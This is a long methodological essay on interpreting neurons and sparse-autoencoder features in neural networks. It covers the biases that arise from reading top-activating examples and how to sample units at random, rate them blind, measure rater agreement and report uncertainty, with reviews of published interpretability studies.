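Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the whole range of activations, not just the top ten examples, to check whether BERT has any global concepts. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences in a collection by activation and split them into five equal groups. They then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest group to the highest. Five groups in random order would show a steady trend 2 times in 120 (1.7%).

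Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, so the directions carry some information. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections, though this is more than the roughly 0.5% expected if trends in the four collections were independent. Some of the meaning was therefore global, but most of it did not carry over from one collection to another.

The patterns that did carry over were rarely the kind people write on labels. The quotation mark had steady trends along 125 of the 768 neurons, "can" along 120 and "is" along 99. A reader looking at ten questions about songs is unlikely to notice how often they contain "is".

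Besides suggesting a false meaning, a list of top examples can hide a real one. Suppose a direction combines ten global concepts, and every sentence in the collection is about exactly one thing. The top ten might then contain one sentence for each concept, and the reader would see no pattern. An unclear list is therefore poor evidence that a unit has no meaning.

A few odd sentences also dominated the lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the top ten for 56 neurons, and one about a Noel Gallagher song in the top ten for 40. The 1% of Quora sentences that lay farthest from the others filled 48% of top-ten places. This may partly explain why neuron 221 seemed to respond to songs, since questions that quote song titles are among the strangest sentences in the collection. But it can't fully explain the illusion, which persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the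 most distant 1%, and even 10%, of sentences. It is still worth checking whether an example that seems to show what a neuron means also appears at the top for dozens of others.

### How far the result reaches

Christian Szegedy and colleagues had already reported in 2013 that random directions could look meaningful. In a network for handwritten digits, the images with the highest activation along a random direction shared features such as a round stroke at the top. These features looked as meaningful as those shared by the top images for a single neuron.

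Later work on image networks partly conflicts with this. *Feature Visualization* found random directions interpretable less often than neurons, and *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. The tie between neurons and random directions in BERT may therefore not hold for other networks.

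BERT's final layer is probably a hard case, because its neurons are active to some degree on every sentence and a single number summarises a sentence that may be about several things. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at two earlier layers only informally, though they believe the illusion occurs there too. They did not study token-level activations, which most later work on language models uses. An SAE feature that is zero on nearly all tokens should be less likely to show a different theme in each collection.

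Some room for error remains. A researcher would still have given unit 1,407, the invented SAE feature, one label based on examples from local newspapers and another based on examples from cookery blogs. Researchers can test whether a label depends on the source of the examples by rebuilding the list from a second, quite different collection, which is the BERT paper's main recommendation. This check takes little work, and it would have ruled out the label "song titles".

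### A test that the label can hardly fail

So far the reader has started with no label in mind. Once she has one, her choice of what to look at can be enough to introduce confirmation bias.

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To discover it, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them each time whether the set followed the rule. They were to announce the rule only when highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

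One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four sets fit the rule, and she announced that the rule was to add two each time. But they would have fit whether she was right or wrong. If she had tried 5, 6, 40, which breaks her rule but fits the real one, she would have discovered her mistake.

Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement, while 22 announced a wrong rule and one never announced any. The six had tried eight sets on average, and the 22 had tried fewer than four. For every set that fit a reason they had written down, the six had tried an average of almost two that didn't. The 22 had tried about one that didn't fit for every four that did. For 18 of the 22, their first guess became at least part of the rule they announced.

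Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, think that what is called "confirmation bias" is often better described as a "positive test strategy". People using this strategy examine cases where they expect to find a property or already know it is present, which Klayman and Ha consider often sensible.

A researcher who reads a unit's top exemplars already knows that the unit is active on all of them, and she checks whether her label fits. Klayman and Ha show that this kind of check can expose a label that is too narrow, because an exemplar that doesn't fit means the unit also responds to something else. Finding out that a label is too broad would take an input that fits the label but leaves the unit inactive, and no such input can be among the top exemplars.

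Even a label that is too narrow will rarely fail to fit the ten examples, because the researcher wrote it while looking at them. If four of the ten had been about rivers, she would have chosen a label that included rivers. When she checks the label against the same list, she is repeating the step that produced it.

Klayman and Ha show that the obvious check, looking for counterexamples among inputs that don't fit the label, can be a poor use of time. Suppose a unit is active on 1% of inputs, the label also fits 1%, and the two groups share half their members. Half of new inputs that fit the label will leave the unit inactive, so a researcher testing them should discover the problem after about two tries. Only about one in 200 inputs that don't fit the label will activate the unit.

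For rare properties, therefore, testing cases where one expects a yes can be a much quicker way to find an error. The student who added two each time was unlucky because every sequence that fit her rule also fit the true one, and Wason had designed the task to make this likely. The inputs in the exemplar list have already shaped the label, so a real test of the label needs inputs that weren't used to write it.

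### Stretching the label and excusing the exceptions

Some of Wason's students kept their rule after he told them it was wrong. In more than half of cases, the next set of numbers they tried still fitted the rejected rule. Three students later announced the same rule in different words. One replaced "the central figure is the mean of the two external ones" with a rule that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two, which is equivalent. Wason compares this to magic, where people blame a spell's failure on how it was pronounced.

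People who label units have more freedom than those students, because nobody tells them when a label is wrong. If an exemplar doesn't fit, they can widen the label to include it.

Someone determined to find a single meaning for neuron 221 could begin with "song titles", widen it to "music" to fit the sentence about Queen's manager, and widen it again to "well-known people and institutions" to fit the RAF pilot and the football stadium. To fit the novels, they would need "named people and institutions, real or fictional". All nine example sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues print contain a proper name, so "proper names" covers all three collections.

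The proper-name label could be true, but it fits every example because it was broadened until it lost most of its content. If 60% of the sentences in a collection contain a proper name, which seems plausible for an encyclopaedia, then at least eight out of ten random sentences will contain one about 17% of the time. Supporting the label requires showing that the neuron responds more to sentences with names than to sentences without them, which no number of examples with names can show.

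Instead of widening the label, a researcher can excuse an exemplar that doesn't fit, by putting it down to noise or assuming it has some connection to the theme that she can't see. Any single excuse may be reasonable, since real units are noisy, but each one lowers the number of matches required. With the 50 narrow themes from before, a researcher who excuses three exemplars out of ten will find a theme in about one random list in 2,200, and one who excuses five will find a theme in about one in 13.

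Calling the unit polysemantic excuses even more examples that don't fit a theme, because it lets two themes share the list. Fifty themes make 1,225 pairs, and if each theme independently covers 10% of sentences, a pair covers 19%. On average, about 0.76 of these pairs would cover at least seven of ten random sentences, compared with 0.0005 single themes. Many units really do respond to two unrelated things, so the explanation is often correct, but it needs much more evidence than a single theme does, and people tend to offer it when they have less.

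Choosing which exemplars to print has a similar effect to one seen in cryo-electron microscopy, where structural biologists work out a molecule's shape by averaging many extremely noisy pictures of it. Software first picks out the patches that seem to contain the molecule, often by comparing them with a template. In *Structure from Noise*, Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2026) ran this step on images of pure noise. They passed the 200,000 patches it selected to standard software that sorted and averaged them without using the template, and the averages still closely resembled the template. Henderson (2013), in *Avoiding the pitfalls of single particle cryo-electron microscopy*, had warned of a related error called "Einstein from noise", in which aligning noisy images with a portrait of Einstein before averaging them brings out his face. Balanov and colleagues show that selection alone is enough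 to produce such a resemblance. A researcher who prints the six exemplars that best match her label is using the label as a template, and readers will see that label in the figure whether or not it describes the unit.

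## How to sample units at random and rate them blind

A researcher can guard against both biases by sampling units at random and having people rate them without knowing where each unit came from. This takes several small decisions, and a poor one can let bias back in. Suppose the researcher from the newspaper example now wants to estimate what share of her SAE's 16,384 features are clean.

### The list of units to draw from

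She first needs a sampling frame, the full list of units she will draw from at random. Her estimate will apply only to that list, so she has to decide which layers to include. Sampling one layer gives a fairly precise answer to a narrow question, while sampling many supports a broader claim but leaves few units per layer. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced a new type of SAE, collected 405 human ratings, five for each SAE. That can be enough to compare types of SAE, but five features are far too few to judge any single SAE.

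She also has to decide whether to count "dead" features, which never activate. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) left out any feature that was inactive on all of 100,000 inputs. This is reasonable because a dead feature has no exemplars to interpret, but a training method that leaves half its features dead can then look as good as one that leaves none dead. If 4,384 of her features are dead and 60% of the other 12,000 are clean, the clean share is 60% of live features and 44% of all features. She can report both figures. She should also say how many inputs she tried, because a feature that activates once in 200,000 inputs will more often than not look dead after 100,000.

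Her sampling frame is also one of many that training could have produced. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In an SAE with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across starts. A random sample from one SAE therefore describes only that SAE. To make a claim about SAEs of that kind, she would need to train several and sample from each.

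A sampling frame can also favor the conclusion being tested. If a researcher discards every feature with a low automated label score and then draws 100 from the rest, she can truthfully write that she inspected "100 randomly selected features", even though she filtered the features before the draw. Drawing only from features that already have labels causes the same problem, because it leaves out the features that nobody could label.

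Narrowing the sampling frame is fine if readers know about it. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, drew 150 features from between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency. The paper explains that the researchers had first compared the most and least stable features in a high-frequency band, where almost no feature was clearly interpretable. They found no difference and then moved to a lower band. A reader who knows this can treat the later result as more tentative, and won't apply it to features that activate often.

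### Drawing units in a way that others can repeat

To draw the sample, the researcher numbers the units and gives a random number generator a starting value, called a seed. The same code, list and seed always produce the same sample, so if she publishes all three, anyone can repeat the draw.

Without them, readers have to take the word "random" on trust. *A Selection of Randomly Selected SAE Features* (CallumMcDougall, 2024) includes a feature that supposedly responds to Christian scripture, which is plausible. Another supposedly responds to events that *The Simpsons* predicted, and its exemplars include humanity's first contact with aliens in 2025. Three others supposedly respond to criticism of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible), criticism of that criticism, and criticism of the criticism of the criticism.

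The post appeared on 1 April and ends by confirming that it was an April Fools' joke. Readers could tell it was a joke from the absurd features, but not from anything about the sampling. If CallumMcDougall had handpicked sensible features instead, the post would have looked like an honest report of a random sample.

Publishing the random seed doesn't fully prevent cherry-picking, because a researcher could try several seeds and publish the one that gives the best sample. Suppose that 38% of her features are clean and she draws 100 features with each of twenty seeds. The best of the twenty samples will be about 47% clean on average. If she draws only 30 features with each seed, the best sample will be about 55% clean on average. Anyone who reran her code with the published seed would get the sample in her paper, so rerunning it wouldn't reveal that she had tried other seeds.

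A researcher can redraw her sample without feeling that she is cheating. She might think the first sample had an unlucky number of odd features, or fix a bug in her display and draw again out of habit. After fixing a bug, she should show the raters the same units again. To rule out trying seeds until she gets a sample she likes, she can first post her sampling frame and code and commit to a seed she can't yet know, such as the winning numbers in next Saturday's lottery.

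### Whether every unit should count equally

A simple random sample gives every unit the same chance. This is usually the best default, but it may include very few units of a kind that interests her, such as features that activate often. She can instead split the frame into groups, called strata, and draw from each. If she draws equal numbers from groups of unequal size, she has to correct for that afterwards. Here is an invented result:

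| How often the features activate | Share of the frame | Clean features in a sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 50% | 10 (20%) |
| Sometimes | 40% | 25 (50%) |
| Often | 10% | 35 (70%) |

Of the 150 sampled features, 70 are clean, or 47%. That overstates the share in the whole SAE, because frequent features make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the frame. Weighting each group by its share of the frame gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.1 × 70% = 37%. She could avoid the weights by drawing 75, 60 and 15 features from the three groups, but 15 is too few for a precise estimate of the clean share among frequent features.

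Some stratified samples are designed to test a score rather than to estimate a base rate. *From Input to Output* (2026) used 40 features spread over different layers and over low, middle and high values of an automated score, to check whether the score agreed with human judgement. That is a good design for this purpose, but the unweighted share of those 40 features that people found convincing would not be an estimate of the share in the whole SAE.

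She might also want important units to count for more. In a simple random sample, each feature counts equally, whether it barely affects the network's output or often decides it. That is right for estimating what share of the features are clean. To estimate how much of the network's behaviour passes through clean features, she should weight each feature by its effect on the output, which she can measure, for instance, by switching the feature off and seeing how much the output changes.

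Rating random features and rating the most influential ones can give quite different answers. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated how interpretable features were on a scale from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8. The 30 features with the largest estimated effect on a subject-verb agreement task averaged 62.3, and the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a task based on people's biographies averaged 81.5. Because the choice of task changed the average by 19 points, a researcher who selects features by their effect should choose the task before seeing any ratings.

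### What the raters see

Raters need to see inputs from the whole range of activations. The label for the Arabic-script feature, for example, fit nearly every strong activation but only a quarter of the weakest ones.

A researcher can divide a feature's activation range into bands with equal numbers of inputs or bands of equal width. Suppose the activations run from 0 to 10 and 90% of them are below 1. Nine of ten equal-number bands then lie below 1, but only one of ten equal-width bands does. Equal-number bands show what the feature usually responds to, while equal-width bands give more room to strong activations, which may matter more to the network. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used equal-number bands. A language model saw four texts from one randomly chosen tenth of the activations, plus an "intruder" on which the feature was inactive, and had to find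 the intruder. Reporting the results for each tenth separately shows whether the feature is still recognisable when it is only weakly active.

Some units also have negative activations. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a neuron in a network trained on Python code that activates most positively on the keyword "for" and most negatively on the function "sorted". A rater who saw only the positive activations would miss the neuron's response to "sorted".

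If the raters are also judging a label, they need inputs on which the unit is inactive, to find out whether the label is too broad. The benchmark SAEBench includes both active and inactive inputs. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), it takes 12 of a feature's strongest passages, 7 weaker ones chosen with a preference for higher activations, and 10 random ones. A language model writes a label from 15 of these passages, and the benchmark tests the label on the other 14.

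Purely random inputs are a poor test when the concept is rare. If it appears in one image in a thousand, 180 random images have about a one in six chance of including it. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, address this with importance sampling. They use an image model that takes little compute to guess where the concept appears. Based on these guesses and the neuron's activations, they show raters more of the images that are most informative about how well the neuron matches the concept. They then correct for the uneven sampling, so an image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much. This cut the number of images they needed by a factor of about 13 compared with uniform sampling.

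### Setting the standard and hiding the source

The researcher should write a rubric that defines "clean" before anyone sees a unit. Published studies have used different standards. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) asked raters whether they could explain a feature's behaviour, particularly on its strongest examples. The raters for *Jumping Ahead* judged whether a feature was mostly monosemantic, using examples from its full range. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, the raters looked for a clear pattern in all 20 top exemplars and in the weaker ones. The percentages from these studies aren't comparable, because the same feature could easily pass one standard and fail another.

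Two researchers who study randomly chosen weights in the Python network set a much stricter standard. According to Lin and colleagues, they want to understand each weight well enough to write a pattern or short program that correctly predicts when the weight matters. I suspect few SAE features would meet this standard today, but it leaves very little room for generous interpretation.

Many rubrics allow raters to answer "maybe", and the researcher has to decide beforehand how to count it. With 38 yeses, 20 maybes and 42 noes, she could report either 38% or 58% of the features as interpretable. A numerical score needs a pass mark for the same reason. In the Boltz-1 study, the main standard was finding the intruder at least half the time, compared with a fifth of the time by guessing. The released code also includes a weaker standard, significantly better than chance, which 61 of the 141 scored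 features met. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* states that all its results use the stricter standard.

She then mixes in decoys, such as lists of random inputs, formatted exactly like the real units. She uses them mainly to measure how often her raters see a theme where there is none.

Raters shouldn't know which items are decoys, or which model, layer or method a unit came from. Someone who has spent a year on a new kind of SAE will probably look harder for a theme in its features than in a rival's. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed raters features from their new SAEs and standard ones in random order, without telling them which SAE, layer or part of the network each feature came from. They note in a footnote that, because of a debugging problem, raters saw features from the attention parts of one model separately and so knew where those features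 came from. Reporting such a lapse lets readers check whether the result holds without the affected features.

Blinding can also fail when details of an item reveal its source. A feature numbered 100,000 can't come from an SAE with 16,384 features, and a web address may contain the model's name. Images can show the style of the method that generated them. For *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two language models rated sets of generated images for 100 random SAE features without seeing the names of the methods. But if one method tends to produce sharper pictures, a rater could soon learn to recognise it. A simple way to test the blinding is to ask raters at the end to guess the source of each item and check whether they do much better than chance.

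### How well the raters agree

At least two people should rate each unit without talking to each other. Suppose that two raters judge 100 units as follows:

| | Rater B says yes | Rater B says no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A says yes | 50 | 15 |
| Rater A says no | 15 | 20 |

They agree on 70 units, which sounds fairly good. But each says yes to 65% of units, so even if they answered at random at those rates, they would both say yes 42% of the time and both say no 12% of the time. That makes about 54.5% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

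κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.34.

The two researchers who rated the 40 features in *From Input to Output* agreed on 92.5% of them. Their kappa was 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so they were probably responding to something they both saw.

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the raters both said yes to 68 units, both said no to 2 and disagreed on 30, with each rater saying yes to 15 of those, they would still agree 70% of the time, but kappa would be −0.06. It is best to print the full table so that readers can see how much of the agreement comes from each answer.

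The table also shows how much the headline figure depends on the rule for combining the raters' answers. In the example, 50% of units are clean if both raters must say yes, 65% by either rater's own count, and 80% if one yes is enough. A researcher who chooses the rule afterwards can change the result by up to thirty percentage points. The raters can discuss their disagreements, but she should keep their original answers and calculate kappa from those, because agreement after discussion may only mean that the more confident rater won the argument.

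Looser measures can greatly overstate how well raters agree. For *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine evaluators scored an interpretability system on seven qualities, such as correctness and specificity. On average, two evaluators' scores were within one point of each other 78% of the time and equal 32% of the time, yet a multi-rater kappa was about zero. The paper attributes this to evaluators with different expertise using the scale differently. That may be part of it, but two people choosing at random among three neighbouring scores would also be within a point of each other 78% of the time and match 33% of the time.

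A similar gap can appear when a language model replaces human raters. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini predicted whether 30 features would be active on given texts. The model matched the people on 97.3% of predictions, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. If a feature is inactive on most texts, two raters can agree on nearly all of them by usually answering "inactive".

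Even a majority vote can be misleading when the concept raters are looking for is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues found that crowdworkers were wrong about 23% of the time when asked whether an image contained a given concept. An earlier version of the same work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), put the error rate at 13%, perhaps because it tested only clear concepts such as "lizard". With a 23% error rate and a concept that appears in 5% of images, an image that two out of three raters say contains the concept has only about a 15% chance of containing it. If all three say so, the chance is about 66%. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the ratings into a probability instead of taking a vote, although their formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently.

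Double rating halves the number of units that raters can cover, so 200 ratings cover 100 units instead of 200. If raters' time is scarce, a reasonable compromise is for both to rate a random part of the sample, perhaps 50 units, and split the rest.

### How much a sample can tell you

Suppose the researcher's raters call 38 of 100 features clean. Another sample would have given a slightly different number, so she needs a range. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a proportion. With a sample of n units of which a share p are clean, its ends are

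[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Her result gives a range of 29% to 48%. If she repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true share.

| Clean units in the sample | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 12% to 77% |
| 11 of 30 | 37% | 22% to 54% |
| 38 of 100 | 38% | 29% to 48% |
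| 114 of 300 | 38% | 33% to 44% |
| 380 of 1,000 | 38% | 35% to 41% |

She needs about four times as many units to halve the width of the range. The size of the SAE hardly matters, so a sample of 100 is about as informative for 262,144 features as for 16,384, just as a pollster doesn't need a bigger sample for a bigger country.

If none of 60 sampled units is clean, clean units could still make up a few per cent of the total. The one-sided 95% upper limit on their share is about 5%, the solution of (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05. At that share, a sample of 60 would contain no clean units 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives roughly the same limit. The upper end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 6%.

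These ranges account only for chance variation in which features were sampled, not for rater error. Suppose the raters recognise 90% of clean features but also call 20% of unclear ones clean. They would then rate 38% of features as clean when the true share is only about 26%. A larger sample would narrow the ranges without correcting this error. The ranges also assume a simple random sample, so a stratified one needs a calculation that includes its weights.

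### Reporting the failures

After the rating, she may want to drop features that look broken, perhaps because all their exemplars are the same cookie notice or a string of punctuation. If she drops 25 of these, none of them clean, her result rises from 38 of 100 to 38 of 75, or 51%. That is above the top of the original interval, even though she hasn't learned anything new about the SAE.

She may have good reasons to exclude such features, but she should write the rule before the draw and apply it to the whole frame. If she discovers a problem later, she can report the result with and without the affected units. The Boltz-1 paper reports both the number of features sampled (150) and the number that passed its screen (141), so readers can work out how much the other nine could change the result.

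The paper should then list every sampled unit with its number, each rater's answer, and any label they proposed. The failures are often the most useful part for other researchers, who may spot a theme the raters missed. They may also find that a unit the raters passed has a much simpler explanation.

### Public galleries and their limits

Readers can check much more if they can look at every unit. OpenAI's Microscope, the site where Casper found his random pictures, covers every neuron in the significant layers of its networks and gives each one its own link. Its announcement describes a researcher who claims that a neuron detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector. Anyone can open the three neurons and decide in seconds, rather than minutes, whether they agree with the claim.

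Johnny Lin's Neuronpedia does something similar for language models, and has a button that jumps to a random feature, which readers can use to quickly test a claim about prevalence. If 90% of an SAE's features are clean, as a paper might imply, the chance of finding four or fewer clean ones in a random ten is about 1 in 7,000. A reader who finds so few has good reason to ask the researchers how they chose their features, though she has to make sure that her ten come from the right SAE, and she isn't rating them blind.

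A gallery may not cover everything a paper discusses. When the programmer Simon Willison tried OpenAI's viewer for SAE features, he noticed a message saying that only 65,536 features were available and that their examples came from a public dataset, not the company's internal training data. A unit can look quite different on another dataset, as neuron 221 did.

Galleries also make cherry-picking easier. On Neuronpedia, anyone can search more than 50 million features by the meaning of their labels and save the results as a list to share. In a collection that size, a one-in-a-million coincidence will turn up about fifty times, and searching makes those cases easier to find.

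The people who run a gallery can also steer its visitors toward particular units. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows all the units in nine layers and recommends layer 4c. OpenAI's viewer had a button for random features but showed some interesting ones on its homepage. Willison wrote about the feature he found most interesting, which seemed to respond to divine approval, to patients listing their medicines for a doctor, and to news reaching the Admiralty.

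## What random samples of units have found

Several groups have rated random samples of units, or scored every unit in a network, and published the failures along with the successes. The most detailed of these studies appeared between 2019 and 2024 and examined networks that are now old. The share of units they counted as successes ranges from about 3% to about 60%, though some studies report an average score instead. Much of this range comes from differences in how the studies defined success.

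### A theme within two minutes

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested whether changing a language model's design would make its neurons easier to interpret. They replaced the function that turns each neuron's weighted sum into an activation. In the new function, large values in a layer suppress smaller ones, so that 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. They hoped this would lead the model to represent each concept with a single neuron.

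Researchers trained models of five sizes, from one layer to 64, each in a standard and a new version. They drew 60 neurons at random from each of the ten models and another 60 from a control model, for a total of 660. Some of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 passages, each a few paragraphs long, on which it was strongly active. After a minute or two, they marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

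In the four smaller sizes, about 35% of neurons passed in the standard models and about 60% in the new ones. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 33% and 42%. With only 60 neurons in each group, a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance, so these ratings can't show whether the change helped the largest model.

The raters also applied the rule differently. Two passed about 40% of the standard neurons, while the third passed about 20%. When the raters discussed the difference afterwards, the third seemed to have been less willing to ignore small activations. All three passed about 60% of the new models' neurons, so the apparent benefit of the new design was twice as large for the third rater as for the other two.

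The passages came only from the top of each neuron's range, which is a particular problem for this design because the network can still use weak activations to carry other concepts. The new function shrinks them, but a later step can scale them up again, and Elhage and colleagues found some evidence that the network uses them this way. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, especially for models designed to have tidy strong activations. The 60% is best read as the share of neurons whose strongest activations have an obvious theme.

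### Ratings across the whole range

Bricken and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, tried to fix this when they compared SAE features with neurons. They divided each unit's activations into 11 bands of equal width, from zero to the maximum. One member of the team then scored bands separately, without knowing whether the unit was a feature or a neuron. The score reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, how well the activations fitted it, and whether it matched the tokens that the unit made more likely to come next.

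In a study by Bricken and colleagues, one rater scored 412 bands from 162 units. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature band scored 12. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 "quite interpretable", though they called this judgement very subjective.

The median shows that at least half of the feature bands scored 12 or more, but the proportion above 8 could be 55% or 95%. The median of 0 for neurons is also consistent with Elhage and colleagues' finding that 35% of neurons in standard models have a theme, because the median neuron would be among the other 65%.

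There was only one rater, so agreement between raters can't be checked. Bands from the same unit share a hypothesis, so the sample is closer to 162 independent judgements than to 412. The sampling frame left out 11% of the SAE's 4,096 features: 168 that were never active on 100 million examples, and 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million and behaved oddly in other ways.

The gap between features and neurons is still large, and features also did better than neurons in a different kind of test. The language model Claude wrote a label for each unit and then judged, from the label alone, whether the unit would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

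### Recognising what activates a unit

A person can have a good sense of what a unit responds to without being able to put it into words. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested for this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using 767 randomly chosen units from nine image networks. They picked a layer at random and then a unit from that layer, so that later layers, which usually have more units, did not dominate the sample.

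Crowdworkers saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then had to choose which of two new images activated the unit more strongly. Thirty people judged each unit. Nobody wrote or read a label, so a bad label could not be made to seem right by interpreting it loosely.

When the two new images came from the extreme ends of the unit's range, people chose correctly about 80% of the time across the networks. Guessing gives 50%, so this doesn't mean that 80% of units were interpretable. People who recognised the answer in 60% of trials and guessed in the rest would score 80%. They might recognise it every time for 60% of units, or some of the time for every unit.

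Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme images. Performance fell sharply even when the strongly activating image came from the 99th percentile of activations in the dataset. Units that people had found easy in the first test were not reliably easy in the second. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This is evidence against the objection that the harder test was unfair because a unit might respond to one thing at its highest activations and to something else lower down.

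The networks differed little in how interpretable their units were, although the newest were, if anything, harder to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest one tested. Units within a network differed much more, so a handful of them is a poor guide to the rest.

In a similar test in the 2026 Boltz-1 study, 43% of the scored features met the weaker of the study's two standards.

### Scores for every neuron in a model

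Testing every unit removes sampling uncertainty, but so far this has required replacing human judges with a cheaper method. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running their test on GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by having a language model use it to predict the neuron's activations, then measuring the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The average score was 0.151. According to OpenAI's own summary, which AI Singapore (2024) reposted under the same title, the vast majority of the labels scored poorly.

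High scores did not guarantee good labels either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested some of these labels against a stricter standard, which required the neuron to be active on all text that refers to the concept and no other text. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates. Changing the neurons' activations also had little or none of the implied effect on the model.

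A year later, Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce labelled all 458,752 neurons in the 32 layers of the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024). Each neuron got two labels because its activations can be positive or negative. Labelling and scoring together cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

A language model wrote 25 candidate labels for each direction of each neuron, and the label that best predicted activations on separate passages was selected. On a random sample of 100 neurons, predictions from the selected labels had an average correlation of 0.61 with actual activations on passages not used to select them. Labels from a human expert, who saw the same exemplars and could revise the labels after seeing their scores, averaged 0.55.

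The sharp improvement over 0.151 can't all be credited to better labels, because the two studies used different subject models, text and prediction models. In the Transluce study, each neuron was also highly active on 20 of its 25 test passages, so the score mostly reflects behaviour at the top of its activation range. Choi and colleagues mention "bible" neurons that are active on text unrelated to the Bible.

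Average scores also fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again. In several layers, the scores formed two clusters, with many neurons scoring well and many scoring badly. An average of 0.61 can hide such a split, which is a good reason to publish the distribution.

### The butterfly unit

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has a unit that looks like a detector for Monarch butterflies. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) show in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that whether it counts as one depends on the measure used. They examined 5,210 randomly selected units in the network's last three hidden layers. They recorded each unit's activation on 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly, 1,241 of which showed Monarchs.

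| Measure applied to the butterfly unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of its 60 most activating photographs that show Monarchs | 59 of 60 (98%) |
| Difference between its average activation on Monarchs and on other photographs, divided by their sum | 0.92 |
| Share of all Monarch photographs that are among those 60 | 59 of 1,241 (5%) |
| Share of Monarch photographs that don't activate it at all | 72 of 1,241 (6%) |

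Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images showed the same kind of object. This unit easily meets that criterion, but with a threshold set at the lowest activation among those 60 images, it misses 95% of the butterflies.

Lowering the activation threshold includes more Monarch images but also more images of other things. To balance the two, Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised "informedness", which is the share of Monarch images above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus one. The unit's highest informedness was 0.82, but nearly all the images above that threshold showed something other than a Monarch.

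This last result is less damning than it sounds, because Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs. A detector that responded to 90% of them and 8% of everything else would have an informedness of 0.82, yet about 98% of its responses would be false alarms. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown visual feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. This seems right and is useful to know, but it is a different label from "Monarch butterfly".

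Different measures can also lead researchers to test different labels for the same unit. An earlier version of the work, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), describes a unit whose average activation was highest for maypoles, with chainsaws almost level. Orangutans were the most common class among the 100 photographs that activated it most, at 14%. Depending on the measure, a researcher could give this unit any of these three labels, but none would describe it well.

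### Why the shares don't fit on one scale

The size of the problem is easiest to see where researchers applied two standards to the same units:

| Units | More lenient standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2,239 units in AlexNet's last hidden layer (Gale and colleagues) | 66% have a difference in average activation above 0.9 for some class | 0.6% have one class filling more than 90% of the top 60 photographs |
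| 2,048 units in the layer before it (Gale and colleagues) | 21% of individual answers were that the pictures had an object in common | For 3% of units, at least 80% of raters gave that answer |
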